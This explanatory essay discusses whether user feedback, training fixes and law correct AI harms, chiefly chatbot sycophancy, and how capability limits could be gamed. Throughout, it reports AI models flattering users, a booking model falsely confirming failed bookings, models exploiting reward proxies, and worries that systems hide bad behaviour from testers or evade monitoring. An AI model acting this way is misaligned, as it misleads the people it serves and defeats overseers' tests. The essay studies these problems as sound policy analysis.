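The harm from the ChatGPT update came closest to being fully corrected, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. One company controlled the product, the change was only days old, and the people affected were customers who could complain. Nobody has comparable control over the use of AI in job applications. Employers can't withdraw AI from the market, so they could only look for other evidence of ability.

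Even a quick correction may come too late for some people. OpenAI could restore an earlier model, but that could not undo a decision somebody had already made based on flattering advice.

### The case for self-correction

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It argues that people can control AI with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and liability. It also argues that benefits and risks arise mainly when organizations put AI to use, which takes time and leaves many chances to intervene.

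It is easier to argue that feedback will correct these harms in time if the models have no goals. A model without goals does not conceal its faults or resist being replaced, and OpenAI reduced much of its model's flattery overnight by rewriting the model's instructions. Any resistance to correction then comes from people, who respond to complaints, prices and laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of market correction is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, although it was too early to say how much these would hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the link between safety and success causal, but four companies are a small sample. Cruise's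 failure also owed much to a regulator, so the example is better evidence that markets and governments together correct unsafe companies than that customers alone do.

Competition has often made companies less safe, as the essay acknowledges. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpacking plants all cut safety to compete, because customers and workers could not judge safety and companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. This stopped once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Regulators have also corrected a fast process with no single culprit. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, they introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

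Organizations also extend trust gradually, so a system that misreads simple instructions will fail in minor jobs long before anyone gives it important ones. This is a good argument about power grids and hospitals, but a general chatbot can end up doing more serious work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, people started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, although the model had passed no test for that role. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that it had not seen as much of this use even a year earlier.

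Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as an exception to their optimism. The time, place and manufacturer involved in a car crash are easy to identify, whereas researchers still disagree about how social media feeds affect people. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The harm from flattering advice is hard to trace, like that of social media, because a friendship that ends after a bad conversation might have ended anyway.

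They make further concessions in later writing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that the harms of sycophancy took most observers by surprise, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, had not materialized. Since prediction works so badly, they recommend resilience, and they say they should have been clearer that it also matters for diffuse harms. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The essay is mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks, and in it they admit that the American government has done little to build resilience. The optimistic case therefore depends partly on work that governments have yet to do.

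American states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose objects that many of the bills copy ineffective approaches from social media, so governments may react quickly and still fail to address the cause.

### The case against

Customers leave a bad product only if they can tell it is bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

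But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given before the message is sent can't reflect that regret. The researchers note that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings would be accurate and the harm harder to define.

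Complaints, polls and sales figures are proxies too, and a company can optimize them. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people harmful advice and 40 of them complain. Complaints would fall to about 20 if the developer halved the number of harmful answers, but also if it made the answers so reassuring that only a fifth of the people harmed complained. A developer that selects versions by counting complaints can't distinguish these outcomes and may keep whichever is easier to produce. OpenAI's April update had a similar weakness, since thumbs-up ratings helped both to train it and to judge it.

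Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were more like car safety. Manufacturers crash test cars, drivers try them on quiet roads, and a fault that gets through usually causes a handful of accidents and then a recall. Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why AI may be different:

- A system might hide its bad behaviour from testers, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping.
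- It might behave well only until it has power, like King Lear's daughters.
- The systems available for study may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, such as deception.
- Later systems may be so much more capable than people that earlier tests reveal little about them.

Lear's daughters and Armstrong had aims of their own, but selection can have similar effects in a model without goals. Williams and colleagues' booking model, for example, learned a harmful behaviour that their filter missed, without needing to hide anything. A company could act like Lear's daughters by making its product worse once customers depend on it. The worry about weak systems is somewhat less convincing now that researchers have observed deception in leading models, but it still applies to harms that appear only when most of a society uses a product.

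Karnofsky also borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, relying on interviews or a work trial. Some candidates are schemers who want the money, while others are sycophants who will please the child now at the child's long-term expense. Schemers resemble models with hidden goals, but training for approval could produce a model that acts like a sycophant and has no hidden goal. Asking whether the child is satisfied won't expose sycophants, because they are good at satisfying the child.

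Outsiders who might notice the harm often lack access to the evidence. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, describes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* how platforms gave researchers access and later withdrew it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2023, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring posts on Facebook and Instagram. Belli argues that chatbots are harder to audit than feeds because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Researchers may have to ask people to donate their chats, which is slow.

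### Repeated measurements of sycophancy

Researchers can still question the models directly. Newer models should be more sycophantic if competition steadily rewards flattery, and less so if feedback steadily corrects it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024. They estimated that the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning fell by 0.24 percentage points a year. Even if that trend were real, it would take about 40 years to lower the share by ten points.

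*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was modest, in that a random answer from 2.5 would be more sycophantic than one from 2.0 only 19 percentage points more often than the reverse. The difference between 2.0 and 3.0 was not statistically significant, so generation 3.0 lost the increase without improving on the original level. It is unclear from the scores whether Google corrected the problem deliberately.

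Other evidence points to a real improvement. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested how three models from 2024 responded when users expressed debatable opinions. The models agreed less often and stayed neutral more often than GPT-3.5-generation models had in earlier studies. The paper credits developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy, but warns that neutral responses can leave users without a clear answer. A developer who measured only agreement would still count those responses as progress.

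A common test has a similar weakness. It counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on both how much the suggestion influences the model and how strongly the model initially favoured the correct answer. Suppose an older model favours the right answer by a margin of 1, and the user's suggestion shifts it by 2 towards the wrong one, so it switches. A newer model with a margin of 3 would keep its answer after the same shift. The newer model would look less sycophantic, but it could still switch on harder questions, where its margin is smaller.

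These measurements are evidence against both a runaway race towards flattery and steady self-correction. But they cover models, not the people who use them. Among conversations that Claude users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but possible reasons include new models, a change in which users submit ratings, and growing trust in the chatbot. If trust is the reason, the harm could grow even if the models' test results didn't change.

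### Sudden changes and familiar levels

Feedback seems to work much better against a sudden change than against a level of harm people are used to. OpenAI removed the April update in about five days. But its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback.

When a product changes suddenly, millions of people can compare it with the version they used the day before. The latest update is the most likely cause, and the developer usually still has the previous version. These advantages are missing when a product has always behaved the same way. People who have only ever used flattering chatbots, or who grew up with ranked feeds, have nothing to compare them with.

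A developer's own tests can also miss gradual change. Suppose a company rejects any update that raises the share of flattering answers by more than three percentage points over the previous version. Five updates that each add two points would all pass, for a total increase of ten. If the company had compared each update with the original version, it would have rejected the second one. Measurements since 2024 show no such drift across the industry, but a test that compares each version only with the previous one would not reveal it.

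Feedback can even work against a correction when users have grown used to the earlier behavior. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI partly restored GPT-4o in August 2025, within 24 hours of the backlash against GPT-5. Users' complaints helped to bring back the flattery that complaints in April had helped to reduce, when OpenAI took several days to withdraw the flattering update. Some customers may have had good reasons to want GPT-4o back, and switching on an existing model is easy. But in both cases OpenAI responded to people who disliked a change.

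Flattery may also do less harm once users get used to it. If users correct for the flattery they expect, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, a sudden rise does the most damage, and a stable level does little even if nobody ever lowers it. But users can correct for flattery only while the answers still contain information. An experienced user can subtract the two points that a chatbot adds to its honest rating of every draft, but can't correct the ratings of a chatbot that gives every draft nine out of ten, because they no longer depend on the draft.

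## Remedies in training, in product decisions and in law

Feedback from users often arrives late, so many proposed remedies change the selection process before it arrives. They may apply to training, to a company's choice of which version to launch, or to the market it competes in. Most add another measure, which companies can also over-optimize.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance on the true goal starts to decline. A developer can have experts rate a sample of answers at regular intervals and keep the version with the highest rating. But choosing the highest rating also selects for luck. Suppose experts judge 200 answers from each of 50 saved versions, and every version has a true approval rate of 80%. If the errors are independent, the best-rated version will look about six percentage points better than it is. Rating the chosen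 version again on fresh answers would reveal the overestimate.

Developers also limit how far a model can move from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. They maximize

average reward − λ × KL,

where λ sets the price of moving away. The best possible result follows the formula that Shapira and colleagues used to analyse sycophancy, with 1/λ as the optimization pressure. If a model flatters users in 10% of its answers and flattery earns one extra point, training raises the share to 69% when λ is 1/3, but only to 13% when λ is 3.

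The penalty does not distinguish bad changes from good ones. With λ at 3, it would hold back a one-point gain in accuracy just as much as a one-point gain from flattery. It also preserves the reference model's faults. A company that started from one of the flattering versions of GPT-4o and penalized distance from it would keep much of the flattery.

In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score a model reached at a given distance from its starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail when some mistaken rewards are very large, because a model can exploit them while barely moving from its starting point.

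### Several judges, or one who knows the outcome

A developer can also score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose each of three models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of bad answers will be overrated by all three. But if the models share training data and half of each model's mistakes are common to all three, that figure will be at least 5%.

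Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining reward models reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Combinations worked better when each model had its own pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. Even then, all the models shared some mistakes, which training could still exploit. The penalty for unfamiliar answers that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 was also only partly effective, since it nearly stopped the decline on school mathematics but not on harder reasoning tasks.

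Adding more judges doesn't help if none of them can see the harm. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, users rewarded false confirmations because they didn't know the booking had failed. They would have rated those answers very differently after discovering the failure at the airport.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS*. Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers, and evaluators rated the advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Models trained this way were better at helping people achieve their goals, and left them more satisfied, than models trained on immediate ratings.

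The researchers simulated outcomes because real ones can take months. The simulation then becomes part of the proxy, so if it leaves out a consequence, such as a friendship that slowly weakens, training can still favour advice that has that consequence. Ratings collected after real outcomes would avoid this problem, but people may not know whether the advice caused what happened to them.

Companies can apply some of these methods outside training, for example by adding randomness so that a tiny lead doesn't settle the choice. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and picks one at random from the top five instead of always taking the winner. The chosen version's score will then be too high by about 1.4 standard errors on average, instead of 2.0. But if one version really is the best, the company will usually pass it over.

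### Decisions about products

OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns addresses optimization by developers. Such a veto can stop a version that scores well, but it becomes less effective if staff keep resubmitting similar versions. If reviewers have an 80% chance of catching a version that flatters users each time, and their judgments are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will get through. Reviewers should therefore know how many similar versions they have already rejected.

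Measuring long-term satisfaction would correct for answers that please people only briefly, but the company would have to survey former users too. If it surveys only current users, it may reward a product for driving away the people it served badly. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two chatbots. The first serves 900 of them well, and the other 100 leave. The second serves 950 well, and nobody leaves. A survey of the remaining users would show 100% satisfaction with the first and 95% with the second, although the second served more people well.

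Developers can also test directly for manipulative design. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including flattery and attempts to keep a user talking. However, a fixed set of prompts is easy to train for. It may also miss a model that treats most people properly and manipulates only those susceptible to it, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

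Some researchers propose that social media platforms rank posts by agreement across divided groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other approve of a partisan post, while 45% of each approve of a practical one. The partisan post ranks higher by average approval, at 50% to 45%, but the practical post ranks higher, at 45% to 10%, if the platform uses the lower of the two groups' approval rates. X already uses a related rule for Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts, and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

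A campaign could game such a ranking by using fake accounts to pose as members of the other side. If 100 people in the opposing group had rated the partisan post, 64 approvals from fake accounts would lift that group's approval above 45%. The ranking can also favour posts that both groups like at the expense of a third group. In a trial, Stray and colleagues tested rankings with a similar purpose and found a small reduction in polarization, so the approach is promising but unlikely to transform public debate by itself.

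Some companies publicly reject the most obvious proxies for success. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people came back each day, week or month. Its internal goal that autumn of increasing daily users by 5% was therefore consistent with the commitment, even though a chatbot can attract more daily users by flattering them. To check a promise like this, outsiders would need to know which measures the company uses to decide on launches and bonuses, and companies seldom publish them.

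### California's chatbot laws

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It is the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots, according to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Operators must disclose that users are talking to AI and have protocols against harmful content, such as material about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

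From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the California Legislature's bill.

An earlier draft of the California law came closer to regulating the optimization itself. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law has no such requirement. Amendments significantly narrowed the bill and removed mandatory third-party audits, according to a later analysis (California Legislature, 2025). A company can therefore comply with the law and still choose the version of its chatbot that brings people back most often.

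In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also assess risks before releasing new products (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). This requirement applies to the step in the developer loop where OpenAI's process failed in April 2025, but an assessment helps only if it measures the relevant harm.

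The law was part of a package of more than a dozen bills. It also bars social media companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. The laws penalize companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

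Session limits and break reminders restrict one proxy, session length, but companies can still optimize others. A company that can't profit from a single two-hour conversation may try to bring the same person back for four half-hour ones. Sessions would be shorter, but the user would spend as much time with the chatbot as before.

A month before Newsom signed the package, Ambrose had advised against several such measures in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Ambrose opposes legal time limits and age checks for all users, and warns lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or perpetuate a narrative of addiction. Ambrose argues that such restrictions can cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without addressing the documented harms.

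Ambrose's alternative is an optional setting on a phone or computer that marks its user as a child. Parents would enter the child's age once per device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. Unlike a general age check, this would not force chatbot companies to collect more personal data. Ambrose also favours parental controls like those in a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, which would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications.

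A parental setting would protect privacy better than checking everyone's age, but it would not protect children whose parents never used it. Parents also can't see whether a company chose its latest version because it was more flattering. Ambrose's call for transparency could address this if it covered the measures companies use to make such choices. The warning about sycophancy is reasonable in that a legal limit on flattery would be hard to define, but the law could require companies to test for flattery and publish the results without setting a precise limit.

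### European rules and American lawsuits

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including harm to mental well-being, and offer a version of their feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

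The Commission first used the law against explicit rewards for engagement in 2024. TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards permanently from the EU.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main design also broke the law, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. Changing these features is much harder than removing a rewards scheme, because the rest of the app works without the scheme. The preliminary finding does not by itself require TikTok to change anything. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address addictive design in consumer products more widely, but it will have no legal force until lawmakers adopt it.

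American courts act mainly by making companies pay for harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Verdicts for damages and settlements like Character.AI's give other companies a reason to avoid similar designs, though they don't directly specify which measures those companies should stop using.

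Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm if courts can trace only some of it. Suppose a feature earns a company $50 million and does $100 million of damage, but victims can prove the cause of only a fifth of it. The company expects to pay $20 million, so it still profits from keeping the feature. Lawsuits are therefore better suited to severe, documented injuries than to small harms spread across many users.

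### Rules for what competitors choose

A company that gives up a profitable but harmful feature may lose customers to rivals that keep it. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, proposes that a mediator, such as a platform or regulator, influence which AI agents companies and people deploy. In the paper's main example, two parties each pick an agent to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The table shows what each party gains from every combination.

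| First party's model | Second party's model | First party gains | Second party gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Expensive | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Expensive | Cheap | 3.41 | 4.81 | 8.22 |
| Expensive | Expensive, with tool | 2.82 | 4.64 | 7.46 |
| Expensive | Cheap, with tool | 2.51 | 5.04 | 7.55 |
| Cheap | Expensive | 4.84 | 2.24 | 7.08 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
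| Cheap | Expensive, with tool | 4.05 | 2.36 | 6.41 |
| Cheap | Cheap, with tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

The first party always does best with the cheap model, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each therefore gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80, although both would get more by using expensive models without the tool. If the mediator bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table.

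The second party loses 0.05 from the ban, so it has a reason to oppose the ban. A small fee would work as well. If the fee for using the tool were 0.06, the second party would get 3.84 with the tool and 3.85 without it, so it would give the tool up voluntarily.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a ban requires control over the tools people use, and that banning legitimate tools may hold back innovation or encourage people to get around the rules. Payments also need an authority that can collect them, which open-source projects often lack. The totals in the table count only the two negotiators. If the negotiators profited by harming someone else, a mediator that maximized their combined gains could make the harm worse. To avoid this, the mediator would have to count outsiders' welfare too, and some of their losses would be hard to measure.

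### Perplexity as a safety limit

A shared limit on the capability of AI models could also reduce the pressure to compete, if companies agreed on how to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pretraining loss, which researchers often report instead, is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

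Pachocki argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone.

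Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the measure on 30 November. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

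In return, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

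OpenAI's own figures point to the same problem. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Perplexity has since improved sharply, so a limit might restrain future models more than it would have restrained those two.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The limit would reverse the usual incentive by giving companies a reason to want a bad score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every word containing that letter a probability of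 zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would easily notice a missing letter, but a developer could use a subtler trick. It could make a model assign half of all probability to nonsense words, then filter them out before anyone used the product. Each real word would get half its former probability, so a perplexity of 4 would become 8, but the product's answers would stay the same.

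Some differences would arise without any intent to cheat. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and developers usually calculate perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 400 on the same passage, one that divides it into 250 tokens has a perplexity of about 5, while one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of about 7.4, even though both predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem. Larsen and colleagues also think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies.

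The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is the most serious because a company could obey the limit and still increase the danger by moving to a riskier method, whereas gaming the limit would leave the danger roughly the same as having no limit.

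A limit could also let unused progress build up. If companies kept discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, they could advance very quickly once it was relaxed, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on such methods too. They note that almost every proposal for slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that the time gained may still be worth it.

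Kaplan suggests tracking three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together they would be harder to game, since a company would have to disguise its progress on all of them. But companies could still make a model look weak by testing it badly. Larsen and colleagues favour even the simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect that people would notice blatant gaming and improve the rules in response.
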